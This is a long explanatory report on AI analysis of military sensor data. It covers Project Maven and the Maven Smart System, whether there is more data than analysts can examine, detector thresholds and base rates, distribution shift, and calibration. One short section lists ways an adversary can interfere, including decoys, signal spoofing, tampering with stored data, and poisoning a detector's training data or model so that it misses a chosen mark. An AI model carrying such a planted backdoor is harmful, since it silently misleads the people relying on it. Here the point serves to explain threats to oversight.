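# Human oversight of AI analysis of military sensor data and detection of adversarial interference

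## How does sensor data become military intelligence?

Military intelligence is information about foreign countries, hostile forces and possible areas of operations that specialists have collected, examined and interpreted for decision-makers. Much of it starts as sensor data, such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar echoes and intercepted radio signals. A drone camera records only pixels, so a person or a program has to identify a patch of them as a missile launcher, locate the launcher, and determine whether it is the one the commander asked about.

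People used to do nearly all of that work. Software now does much of the initial review, because armed forces collect more than their analysts can watch. It is unclear whether the gap between collection and analysts' capacity is as wide as officials claim, how much the software can do without a person, and whether anyone would notice an enemy tampering with its inputs. The answers all depend on who or what performs each step between the sensor and the commander.

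American doctrine divides intelligence work into six activities: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation (the first examination of the data), analysis and production, dissemination and integration, and evaluation and feedback. NATO's intelligence doctrine, *AJP-2*, has four activities in much the same sequence: direction, collection, processing and dissemination.

### A drone video, from request to report

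Suppose an air commander wants to know the state of the enemy's air defences. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) calls a question this important a "priority intelligence requirement". Planners break it into narrower questions that a sensor could answer, such as where one battery of SA-20 missiles (a Russian-made long-range air defence system) is now. Collection managers at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, look for an aircraft with a suitable sensor. The regional commander keeps the authority to validate and rank the requests. Successful requests go into an annex of the air tasking order, which specifies what the crew should find out but lets them choose the method.

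The crew flies the drone and points its camera. The drone sends the video over a data link, normally with a running record of the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's angle. Without that record, nobody could tell what location the video shows.

The video then goes to the Distributed Common Ground System, the Air Force's worldwide network of sites for examining sensor data. Software decodes and stores the video, and may search it for vehicles or people. An analyst watches it, live or later, marks what matters and writes a report. Air Combat Command's fact sheet *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) describes sites organised into "analysis and exploitation teams", each working on the air commander's priority questions.

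That arrangement is fairly new. Ground crews used to serve one aircraft and work through whatever it sent them. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS) Training, Certification, and Quality Management* (2020) ordered a shift from exploiting every piece of data to having teams pick the best available source for a question. Some video therefore goes unexamined because of policy as well as a shortage of staff.

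The same manual requires two people to review every product before release. Their listed duties are to check format, grammar and compliance with intelligence directives, and do not include going back to the raw video.

A finished report normally goes to all-source analysts, who compare it with other reporting and judge the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information. Under US Air Force doctrine, however, staff should send time-sensitive targeting information and threat warnings immediately, before fully comparing them with other sources. A pilot may therefore act on data from a single sensor, interpreted by a single team. Users of the report are supposed to send feedback, which shapes the next round of requests.

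### A satellite image

A request for a satellite image takes a longer route, from the air component through the intelligence directorate of the regional command, because the intelligence community, not the air commander, controls the national satellites. Demand often exceeds what the satellites can supply, so the doctrine advises staff to ask early and justify the request in detail. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces the US government's maps and imagery intelligence, directs satellite collection around the clock.

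When the satellite passes over the area, it records the scene and sends the data to a ground station. Software there corrects distortions and matches each pixel to a location on the Earth. For radar data, a computer must first build the image from the echoes.

Software then examines the imagery. According to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page on NGA's website, the agency's computer-vision models detect and identify objects in imagery and video, and the agency feeds these detections into several other military platforms. An analyst checks the labels, compares the image with older ones of the same place and writes the report. If the image is ambiguous, the analyst cannot get another look within a minute, as a drone team might. The next usable pass may be hours away, and a mobile launcher can leave in that time.

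### What the sensors can and cannot show

Each kind of sensor records a different physical trace, which is why staff try to check one against another.

| Sensor | What it records | Good for | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Reflected light, mostly sunlight | Shape, colour and markings, in pictures that people read easily | Poor at night; cannot see through cloud, thick smoke or a roof |
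| Infrared camera (thermal) | Heat that objects give off | People, running engines and recently driven vehicles, by day or night | Cloud blocks it; shows no paint or lettering; an object as warm as its background fades into it |
| Synthetic aperture radar (imaging radar that builds a picture from reflected radio pulses) | Echoes of its own pulses | Metal objects and hard edges, at night and through cloud | No colour or text; looks unlike a photograph; moving objects smear or appear in the wrong place |
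| Signals receiver | Transmissions from radios, radars and other emitters | That an emitter is active, roughly where it is and often what type | Silent equipment; whatever stands next to the emitter |
| Ship and aircraft transponders (AIS at sea, ADS-B in the air) | Identity and position that the vessel or aircraft broadcasts about itself | Ordinary civilian traffic over very large areas | Anyone who switches the transponder off or broadcasts false details |

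Unlike other sensor data, transponder data is transmitted by the ship or aircraft being observed. Radar detects a ship by the echo from its hull, while the content of an AIS message depends on whoever set up the ship's radio. Distance also limits what sensors can collect, because an aircraft that stays out of range of enemy missiles can't see as far into enemy territory as one that flies closer.

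None of these sensors records what a building is for. An image may show a walled compound with vehicles in the yard, but an analyst has to infer, often from older records, whether soldiers or schoolchildren use it.

### What an object detector does

The first software to process an image is usually an object detector, a trained model that marks objects with a box, a class label and a confidence score. It learns from images that people have already labelled with boxes. NGA has planned to buy more than $700 million worth of this labelling.

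The detector takes an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A satellite image is usually too large to process at once, so software cuts it into overlapping tiles and joins the results. For each tile, the model draws many boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score for every class it was trained to recognize, such as "truck" or "launcher". A clean-up step removes near-duplicate boxes around the same object. With video, the detector typically works frame by frame, and a second program, called a tracker, links the boxes across frames so that a truck that appears in 300 frames is counted once.

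The detector produces a list of candidates with scores between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the detection threshold, the score above which the system reports a candidate. Suppose an image contains two real launchers and the detector returns four candidates, which are a launcher at 0.91, a fuel truck at 0.62, a second launcher under netting at 0.34 and a shed at 0.32. With the threshold at 0.8, the system correctly reports the first launcher but misses the one under netting. At 0.3, it reports both launchers, but also the truck and the shed. Lowering the threshold therefore raises recall (the share of real targets that the system reports) from one half to one, and reduces precision (the share of its reports that are real targets) from one to one half. The model is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether analysts will face more missed targets or more false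 reports.

The score is easy to misread as a probability. A score of 0.91 for a launcher means a 91 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if somebody has checked, on similar images, that boxes with that score are correct about 91 per cent of the time. The list of classes is also fixed, so a vehicle of a type absent from the training data may get no box or be labelled as the class it most resembles.

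### Putting the detections on one map

A box marking an object in an image is of little use without the object's position on the ground. For drone images, software uses the aircraft's position and the camera's angle to calculate where the line of sight through a pixel in the box meets the terrain. When the camera is pointed at a slant, a small error in its angle causes a large error in the calculated position.

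Once detections from different feeds have coordinates and times, software can check whether they belong together. For example, a signals receiver might place an air-defence radar somewhere inside an ellipse two kilometres long, and ten minutes later a satellite detector might find a launcher inside that ellipse. The program may join them into one entry on the map, which gives the analyst more confidence because two different types of sensor support it. The program can also mistakenly merge two separate vehicles or show one vehicle twice.

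Reports that appear to agree may also come from a single source. US Air Force doctrine warns of "circular reporting", in which several agencies pass on the same information. A reader who receives it by three routes may mistake it for three separate confirmations.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-known system that does all this began with drone video alone. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because analysts were searching footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026). Five years before the launch, *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), from the research institute RAND, had already found that drone video took up the largest share of the ground system's resources.

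Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Sources disagree on when the data company Palantir replaced it. Pigman gives 2024, while *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it was shortly after Google left. The earlier date fits better because an Army corps was already using the software in exercises in 2023. NGA took over the project's imagery work in January 2023.

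"Maven" is strictly the name of the programme, which includes the detection models. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built software that combines sensor feeds, AI detections and targeting tools on one map. It draws a yellow box around each potential target that a model finds in drone video or satellite imagery. The user can confirm or correct the label, choose a target, compare the aircraft that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result. Users can also ask a large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, questions in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

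The system has grown quickly. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He tied the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands.

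A Maven user does not necessarily check detections, though. Terrill (2026) notes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that Marines also file routine situation reports through a Maven application.

CSIS repeats a comparison from those Army exercises, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS doesn't report how many of the cell's targets were correct, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. This consolidation saves a lot of copying between screens, but it probably also lets a false detection spread further than before.

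### Human in, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's output. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect by default while a person watches and can stop them. With a human out of the loop, outputs take effect and nobody can intervene.

Phrases such as "human in the loop" only make sense for a particular step. In the Maven Smart System, a yellow box appears before any person has approved it, while Palantir says a target needs a person's decision. Calling the whole system "human in the loop" hides the difference between these steps.

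When a candidate target falls below the detection threshold, the software draws no box around it, and nobody reviews the omission. A person can check every target the software reports and still have no say over the ones it left out, unless someone also looks at the raw imagery.

### Where interference can enter

An adversary who wants the analysis to come out wrong has four places to work on.

The first place an adversary can interfere is the scene itself. Troops can hide a launcher under netting, build a decoy or paint a pattern that confuses a detector. The sensor still works correctly, but the data it records is misleading.

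An adversary can also interfere with a signal before it reaches the sensor. A transmitter can overwhelm a radar with noise, or it can spoof a receiver by sending false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. If a drone miscalculates its own position because of false satellite-navigation signals, it will put a real vehicle in the wrong place on the map.

Someone with access to a network or an archive can alter the data in transit or in storage. An intruder might replace an image, delete a detection or change a timestamp, even if the camera and the detector are both working correctly.

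Finally, an attacker who can corrupt the model's training data or the finished model file can make a detector miss one type of vehicle or anything that carries a chosen mark. The attacker can do this months before the drone takes off, for example at the office of a contractor that labels the training data.

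## Is there more sensor data than people can examine?

Armed forces justify most of this software by claiming that their sensors collect more data than their analysts can look at. The claim is older than Project Maven. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, the United States had more drone cameras recording than trained people to watch the video, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called VIRAT (Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool) so that analysts could search drone video for an activity, such as a person getting into a car, instead of watching all of it. Three years later the Air Force began flying Gorgon Stare over Afghanistan. This pod of cameras added to the hours of video to watch, because it let a single drone film an area kilometres across, while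 an ordinary drone camera sees a few streets.

Nobody has published precise figures on how much video went unwatched before Maven, as CSIS concedes. It uses a company's estimate instead.

### The 85-year estimate

In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, which sells satellite images to governments, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. CSIS doesn't say how fast this analyst works or whether the 85 years include nights and weekends, so the number of analysts needed to keep up with the imagery depends on what one assumes about both.

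If the 85 years are ordinary working years of 230 eight-hour days, or 1,840 hours, one day's imagery takes about 156,000 hours to review. Keeping up with a year of daily imagery then requires 85 × 365, or about 31,000 analysts. If the 85 years mean nonstop viewing, each day's imagery takes about 745,000 hours, and keeping up requires about 148,000 analysts working normal hours.

The implied pace is believable for someone searching for vehicles, whether the years are ordinary working years or round-the-clock ones. Wyand (2022), in *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, put the capacity of Maxar's satellites at 3.8 million square kilometres a day. If the years are working years, the analyst covers about 24 square kilometres an hour. At 30 centimetres to a pixel, roughly the sharpest detail Maxar then offered, that area fills about 130 computer screens, which leaves 28 seconds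 for each. If the years are round-the-clock, the analyst has a little over two minutes for each screen.

The estimate is also out of date. Maxar's satellite business, now called Vantor, has ten satellites that image about 7 million square kilometres a day, according to *Супутники США скоротили час наведення українських ударів по цілях до 90%*, a Ukrainian news item from Головне в Україні that relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Examining all of those images would take about 57,000 analysts, even at the faster of the two paces, 24 square kilometres an hour.

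No government would hire that many analysts, because the estimate covers every square kilometre the satellites photograph, including empty desert and cloud. It shows that people can't inspect all of the imagery, but not that they can't inspect the part that matters.

### What officials have counted

The government's own counts look more manageable. The National Reconnaissance Office, or NRO, builds and operates American spy satellites. In April, NRO (2026) reported that its new network of many small satellites made more than 400,000 "collections" in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. Examining them all would take about 220 full-time analysts if each collection took an hour, or about 1,700 if each took a working day. The NRO doesn't define a collection, which could be one small picture or a long strip of radar imagery, and the count covers only the new network. Still, examining 400,000 items a year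 isn't obviously beyond a large agency.

Commercial suppliers add to the volume of data. Defense Daily reported, in an undated article, that NGA and the NRO were receiving 50,000 commercial optical images a week. NGA then clarified that these were raw files and that its analysts used 10,000 "operationally relevant" images. Spending an hour on each of those 10,000 images would take 250 people working a 40-hour week.

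NGA's then director gave much larger numbers in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). He said that the agency stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud and delivered over 325 million unclassified images in 2024. Neither number measures new work for analysts. The stored data built up over years, and the delivery count probably includes the same image again each time another user receives it, since it is about 125 times a year's supply of commercial images at 50,000 a week.

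The only figures for growth are forecasts. NGA forecasts a "potential tripling" of data in five to ten years on its website, and in ten years in a 2025 guide to its capabilities. Lieutenant General Bredenkamp (2026), testifying for NGA before the House Armed Services Committee, said that the agency's data intake would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Tripling in ten years means growth of about 12 per cent a year, and in six years about 20 per cent. The NRO expected to quadruple its satellites within a decade, and Defense Daily also reported a forecast of a tenfold rise in signals and imagery collection. To keep examining the same share of the data by hand, the agencies would have to add analysts at the same rates.

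Other official statements are less specific. The NRO's principal deputy director, William Adkins, spoke of "more needles in bigger haystacks" and too few humans to go through them, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. In March, NRO (2026) described its new satellites as collecting "a magnitude more data", which normally means ten times as much. An NRO official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* spoke of "orders of magnitude", which normally means at least a hundred times as much. Neither statement came with a starting figure. AFCEA also reported that Whitworth declined to give the percentage increase he expected in data from space.

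NGA's guide also contains no count of its imagery analysts, so outsiders can't compare the agency's capacity with the volume it receives.

### When a backlog grows

Whether people can keep up depends on how fast items arrive and how fast analysts finish them. If λ (lambda) is the number of items that arrive per hour, c the number of analysts on duty, and μ (mu) the number of items each analyst finishes per hour, then the analysts together finish cμ items per hour. When λ is larger than cμ, the backlog grows by λ − cμ items every hour.

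An air force with 30 drones, each filming for 20 hours a day, would produce 600 hours of video a day, or 25 hours of video every hour (λ = 25). If each analyst gets through half an hour of video per hour on duty (μ = 0.5), allowing for reports and breaks, 40 analysts on duty day and night would get through 20 hours of video every hour and fall five hours further behind. After 30 days, they would have 3,600 hours of unwatched video. To keep up, the air force would need 50 analysts on duty at all times, or about 240 employees working 1,840 hours a year each.

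A team that can handle the average workload can still deliver its reports too late, because work arrives in bursts. In the simplest textbook model, one analyst receives items at random moments and takes a random time over each. An item spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and being reviewed, where μ is the average number of items the analyst can review per hour and λ is the average number that arrive. Suppose the analyst can review six images an hour and receives 5.4. Each review takes ten minutes on average, but an image takes an average of 100 minutes to come back. If 5.94 images arrive per hour, the average rises to nearly 17 hours, by which time a mobile launcher could be gone.

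In practice, teams limit their backlog by skipping feeds, deleting old video or, as the US Air Force now orders, choosing the best source for a question and leaving the others. Overload therefore leaves some footage unwatched, which is a failure only if a person needed to review it.

### Does anyone need to look at it all?

Most imagery shows nothing of military interest, so a program that sets aside the empty pictures can greatly reduce λ. NGA already uses computer vision to help analysts know which images to look at, as Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, explained in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the head of Maxar's imagery business described a similar approach, in which an algorithm identifies changes for customers.

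If software could safely discard 90 per cent of the video in the drone example, λ would fall from 25 to 2.5, and five analysts on duty would be enough. But a person or a program has to examine each picture to find out whether it's empty, and detectors miss some targets, so the labour that can safely be saved depends on how accurately the software identifies video to discard.

Video can also be useful even if no one watches it the day it is recorded. NGA's guide describes how analysts use wide-area surveillance to follow an activity forward in real time or backward through the recording. After a bombing, for example, they could trace a car back to the house it came from. Most of the archived hours will never be needed, so counting them as a backlog would be misleading.

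Agencies can also collect less data or collect it more selectively. Maxar's product chief wants automated scans of coarse imagery to trigger passes by sharper satellites, according to Defense One's *Who tells satellites where to take pictures?* (2024). NGA says that it reserves its most capable sensors for priority questions. This works well for known sites but less well for finding a missile base that nobody suspects, so NGA also runs what it calls broad-area searches. But the agency is making requests easier to send, which will probably bring in more of them. In an exercise, a simplified form cut the time needed to write a request from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth.

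Perhaps the most damaging objection to the claim that there is more sensor data than people can examine comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven. CSIS reports that he said in a March 2026 interview that, before such software, people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. If he is right, software that did all the analysis instantly would have saved only 3 per cent of an analyst's time, while software that halved the gathering time would have nearly doubled an analyst's output. His figures support putting every feed on one map more than they support automating object detection.

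Cukor's split sounds like a rough recollection, and CSIS cites no study of how analysts spent their hours. The split also fits staff who combine many sources better than a crew watching a single drone feed. But others describe the same problem. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said recent intelligence failures in supporting Ukraine were "almost never collection failures" but failures of integration, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

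Central vetting in Kyiv could delay satellite intelligence for Ukraine's forces by hours or even days, and government bodies and military units competed for access to the images. In a six-month trial, small units received Vantor's images directly, about 15 minutes after capture. According to Головне в Україні, the developers and soldiers said the faster delivery cut the time between finding a target and striking it by up to 90 per cent. Part of that reduction came from skipping the central vetting, so it wasn't purely a gain in efficiency.

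The evidence for a shortage of analysts therefore looks strongest for live video, where someone has to watch every feed as it arrives. For satellite images, the public numbers are much less conclusive, and delays in sharing the images may have been as much of a problem as delays in viewing them.

### Twenty people against two thousand

CSIS's comparison of a 20-person targeting cell with the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

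Probasco doesn't say what it meant for the corps to "match" the 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets. She could mean targets per day, minutes from detection to strike or something else, and she gives no score for either cell and no source for the statement. Her interviewees also came from the organisations that built or used the system. She explains that publishing details of a system in operational use would be inappropriate, so better data may exist in classified form.

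The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. Probasco says 20 people were "in" the corps's cell but that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which could include people who prepared data elsewhere. The corps's 20 also had outside help from at least 21 software companies that took part in developing the system and from the people who labeled its models' training images. A fair comparison would count everyone's hours on both sides.

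Conditions differed too. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who could move, hide and shoot back. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with live rounds at practice targets on training ranges, where soldiers don't have to work out whether a family lives nearby. In one exercise the corps searched for training equipment at Fort Liberty in North Carolina and Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

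In his 2025 speech Whitworth made a stronger version of the claim, saying that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, but he again gave no measure.

Probasco gives a sensible reason to expect a large saving: the software replaced slow manual steps as a target passed from analyst to commander to firing unit. This fits Cukor's complaint about gathering data, but doesn't show that one analyst with Maven can examine as much imagery as a hundred without it.

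### Where the bottleneck goes

A detector that screens video also creates work, because someone has to check its alerts. If software screened all 25 hours of video arriving each hour from the 30 drones, analysts would look only at the alerts. At two minutes per alert, one analyst could check 30 an hour.

| Alerts per hour of video | Alerts per hour from the whole fleet | Analysts on duty to check them |
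|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | 5 |
| 20 | 500 | 17 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 120 | 3,000 | 100 |

The air force needed 50 analysts when people watched the video themselves. It needs five if the AI raises six alerts per hour of video, but 50 again if the AI raises one a minute. The alert rate depends heavily on the detection threshold, and when targets are rare, most of the alerts may be false.

NGA already produces more detections than people could check one by one. Whitworth said that the agency was using AI to help sift through "the millions of detects we get a day". If that means two million, about the fewest it could mean, and each takes ten seconds to check, checking them all would take over 5,500 hours a day, or about 1,100 full-time analysts. Many of these detections must be repeats, such as the same parked aircraft in successive images, and a person doesn't need to confirm every one. But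 software both produces the detections and sorts them, and analysts see only part of what remains.

Automation removes the bottleneck if an agency is willing to leave most detections unchecked, but if a person has to approve each result, that person becomes the bottleneck. Army leaders hope that units with Maven will choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, according to Probasco. In a cell of 20, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, even if they did nothing else. A commander who wants people to check the raw video before deciding will need a larger cell or a lower hourly goal.

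## How accurate is automated analysis when targets are rare?

An agency can safely leave most detections unchecked only if few of them are wrong. Officials and vendors often describe reliability with a single percentage, which can mislead even when it is true. Suppose software divides satellite imagery into a million tiles, and 100 of them contain a missile launcher. A program that never reports anything misses every launcher, but its accuracy, meaning the share of tiles it gets right, is 99.99 per cent because it is right about the other 999,900 tiles.

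### A million tiles

Anyone judging a detector needs to know separately how well it performs on tiles with launchers and on empty tiles. Recall is the share of tiles with launchers that the system reports, and the false-positive rate is the share of empty tiles that it reports.

A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would correctly report 95 of the 100 launchers, but it would also report 9,999 of the 999,900 empty tiles. Only 95 of its 10,094 reports would show a launcher, a precision of 0.94 per cent, so an analyst would open about 106 reports for each launcher found. The detector's overall accuracy would be 99.0 per cent, lower than that of the program that reports nothing.

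The base rate (how common launchers are in the imagery) does most of the damage. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

In the example, p is 0.0001. If the same detector examines a known missile base where one tile in ten holds a launcher, p is 0.1 and precision rises to 91 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure to an agency that wanted to search a whole province, where nearly every report would be false.

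A million tiles is a small fraction of a day's satellite imagery. Vantor's satellites photograph 7 million square kilometres a day, which is about 300 million tiles if each tile is 512 pixels on a side and each pixel covers 30 centimetres. At that volume, a 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 3 million false reports a day.

The targets are small as well as rare. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, in 2025 that the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of an image. He said a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the image at an airport passport gate. Good results in face matching are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will perform on satellite images.

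### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the detection threshold cuts false reports, but the detector then misses more real launchers. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off in the same million tiles.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
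| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 70 | 10 | 75% |

At ten seconds a report, analysts would need 28 hours to check every report from the low setting. They would need less than half an hour for the high setting, but it misses 35 more launchers. Going from medium to low finds 15 extra launchers and adds about 9,000 false reports, or 100 minutes of checking for each extra launcher. A commander hunting nuclear missiles would probably accept that, but someone counting trucks at a depot wouldn't.

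A better model can reduce false reports without missing more targets, but the improvement has to be large. If recall stays at 95 per cent and the false-positive rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, precision is still under 9 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, or one mistake in every 10,000 empty tiles, about half of the reports are still wrong.

The five launchers missed at the low setting are among roughly 990,000 unreported tiles, and a person sampling those tiles at random would check nearly 200,000 for each launcher found. Measuring recall in a war therefore takes a great deal of work. It is easier in an exercise because the organisers know where the vehicles are.

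### What the published scores measure

Maven's first field trial, in December 2017, used video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. According to a report reposted by the drone news site UAS Vision, the program correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time after a few days. Just over a week into the trial, after a few software updates, the figure was about 80 per cent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives 80 per cent but credits Defense One, so it is not a second measurement.

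Neither account defines "correctly". The 80 per cent could be the share of real cars that the program found, or the share of its boxes that had the right label. The updates may also have tuned the program to one drone flying over one area, in which case the improvement might not carry over to other drones or areas.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 report from the University of Southern Denmark, cites a comparison Bloomberg published that year. In it, analysts at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent on a cloudy or snowy day. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the 60 and 84 per cent but applies them to "objects" in general. The difference matters because an average over many kinds of object could combine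 a much better score for aircraft with a much worse one for tanks.

If the figures are recall, Maven missed 40 tanks in every 100 and the analysts missed 16. Maven could still have helped by finding some of the tanks the analysts missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, an analyst and Maven together would miss about six in 100 (0.16 × 0.40), but the mistakes are probably related, because a tank under trees is hard for both to spot. Neither summary gives a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many of Maven's reported tanks were real.

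These numbers are also old. CSIS says that "by all accounts" the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, though it gives no newer score. According to the Danish report, Whitworth claimed in May 2024, a few months after Bloomberg's article, that NGA's models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". He and Bloomberg could both be right if they were describing different models, objects or weather, but it is hard to give his claim much weight without knowing the test conditions.

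NGA has said more about how it tests than about the results. In an August 2024 interview transcribed by the Defense Writers Group (2024), Whitworth announced a trial scheme for accrediting AI models that analyse imagery and maps. The scheme evaluates how developers build and test a model and how robust their methods are, which should help to expose careless testing. But he declined to give the number of models or daily detections, saying "I don't think we need to show those metrics". When The Cipher Brief asked about progress the following year, he gave a measure of speed, saying that the delay in running images through the models had improved by 80 per cent.

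Contractors' announcements have the same gap. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Maxar won an NGA contract to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of a satellite pass. Another company, Enabled Intelligence, works with Maxar to validate the models, but the announcement includes no accuracy figure. According to the Danish report, Ukraine's then digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said an intelligence system called Griselda passed on new information in 28 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how often the information was correct.

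Strike results are limited evidence of how accurate the detectors are. The military still classifies which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare otherwise similar strikes with and without it. The journalist Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made American targeting more accurate. This finding undermines claims of proven improvement but doesn't establish that the software made matters worse.

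The human judgments used to check an algorithm's accuracy can themselves be uncertain. According to Maxar (2020), people disagreed about whether a parking space held a car, even in one of the sharpest commercial satellite images. An algorithm counted 1,267 cars in a square kilometre in under half a second, while people took an average of 25 minutes, but whether 1,267 is correct depends on whose count is taken as the truth.

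### Snow, sand and a new viewing angle

Maven's poor performance on cloudy and snowy days probably has two causes. Clouds can completely hide a tank from an optical camera, and training can't recover what the camera didn't record. Snow often leaves the tank visible but changes its appearance. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

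A detector learns whatever features separated targets from background in its training images. If most of those images show dark vehicles on pale sand, the contrast, shadows and vehicle tracks may contribute to the score. Fresh snow can cover the tracks, and whitewashed armour can reverse the contrast. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere.

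When an American cell began supporting Ukraine in February 2022, its AI wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, says Manson, who has reported on Maven for Bloomberg and in a book, in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The cell gathered more satellite imagery, pressed Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight. It trained them on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software "started to find things".

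Her account is good evidence that retraining can work quickly, though she gives no scores from before or after. The circumstances were also unusually favorable, because the column provided many examples of the right vehicles, in the right weather, on a road where everyone knew to look. A few tanks scattered under trees would have provided far fewer examples.

A change of sensor can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as a change of weather. Satellite images show a tank's turret and roof, while images from a low-flying drone may show mostly its side. Radar shows the same tank as a cluster of bright echoes, so a detector trained on photographs is of little use on radar images. Resolution also matters, because a car that covers about 90 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel covers about 13 at 80 centimetres. New camouflage can hide the outline a detector relies on, even if the sensor, season and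 country stay the same.

Manson describes one such transfer, in which developers tried to adapt Maven algorithms made for finding things like tanks in satellite imagery to run on drones, using a large amount of data on Chinese ships. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she says automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these drones. She blames late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, as well as the technology, so distribution shift doesn't fully explain the failure.

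NGA's answer is to keep many models, because "models can be tailored to different situations", Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Someone then has to notice when the situation changes and either choose another model or label new images to train one. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that labelling took more time from analysts who already had targeting and warning work to do. Experienced analysts would also have to spot adversaries who deliberately confuse the models.

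### Is a score of 0.9 right nine times in ten?

A detector is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Developers check this by running it on labelled images, grouping its reports by score, and counting the correct ones in each group. If 700 of 1,000 reports with scores around 0.9 are correct, the detector is overconfident by 0.2.

Developers often average these gaps over all reports to get the expected calibration error. Suppose the detector also makes 3,000 reports with scores around 0.5, of which 45 per cent are correct, a gap of 0.05. The average is (1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.05) ÷ 4,000, or about 0.09. An average this low can look acceptable even though the gap is 0.2 for the reports that users are most likely to trust.

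Developers can easily make the scores more accurate as probabilities by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that the resulting scores fit the labelled images better. For a single class, this doesn't change the ranking of candidates, so the detector gets no better at telling launchers from sheds.

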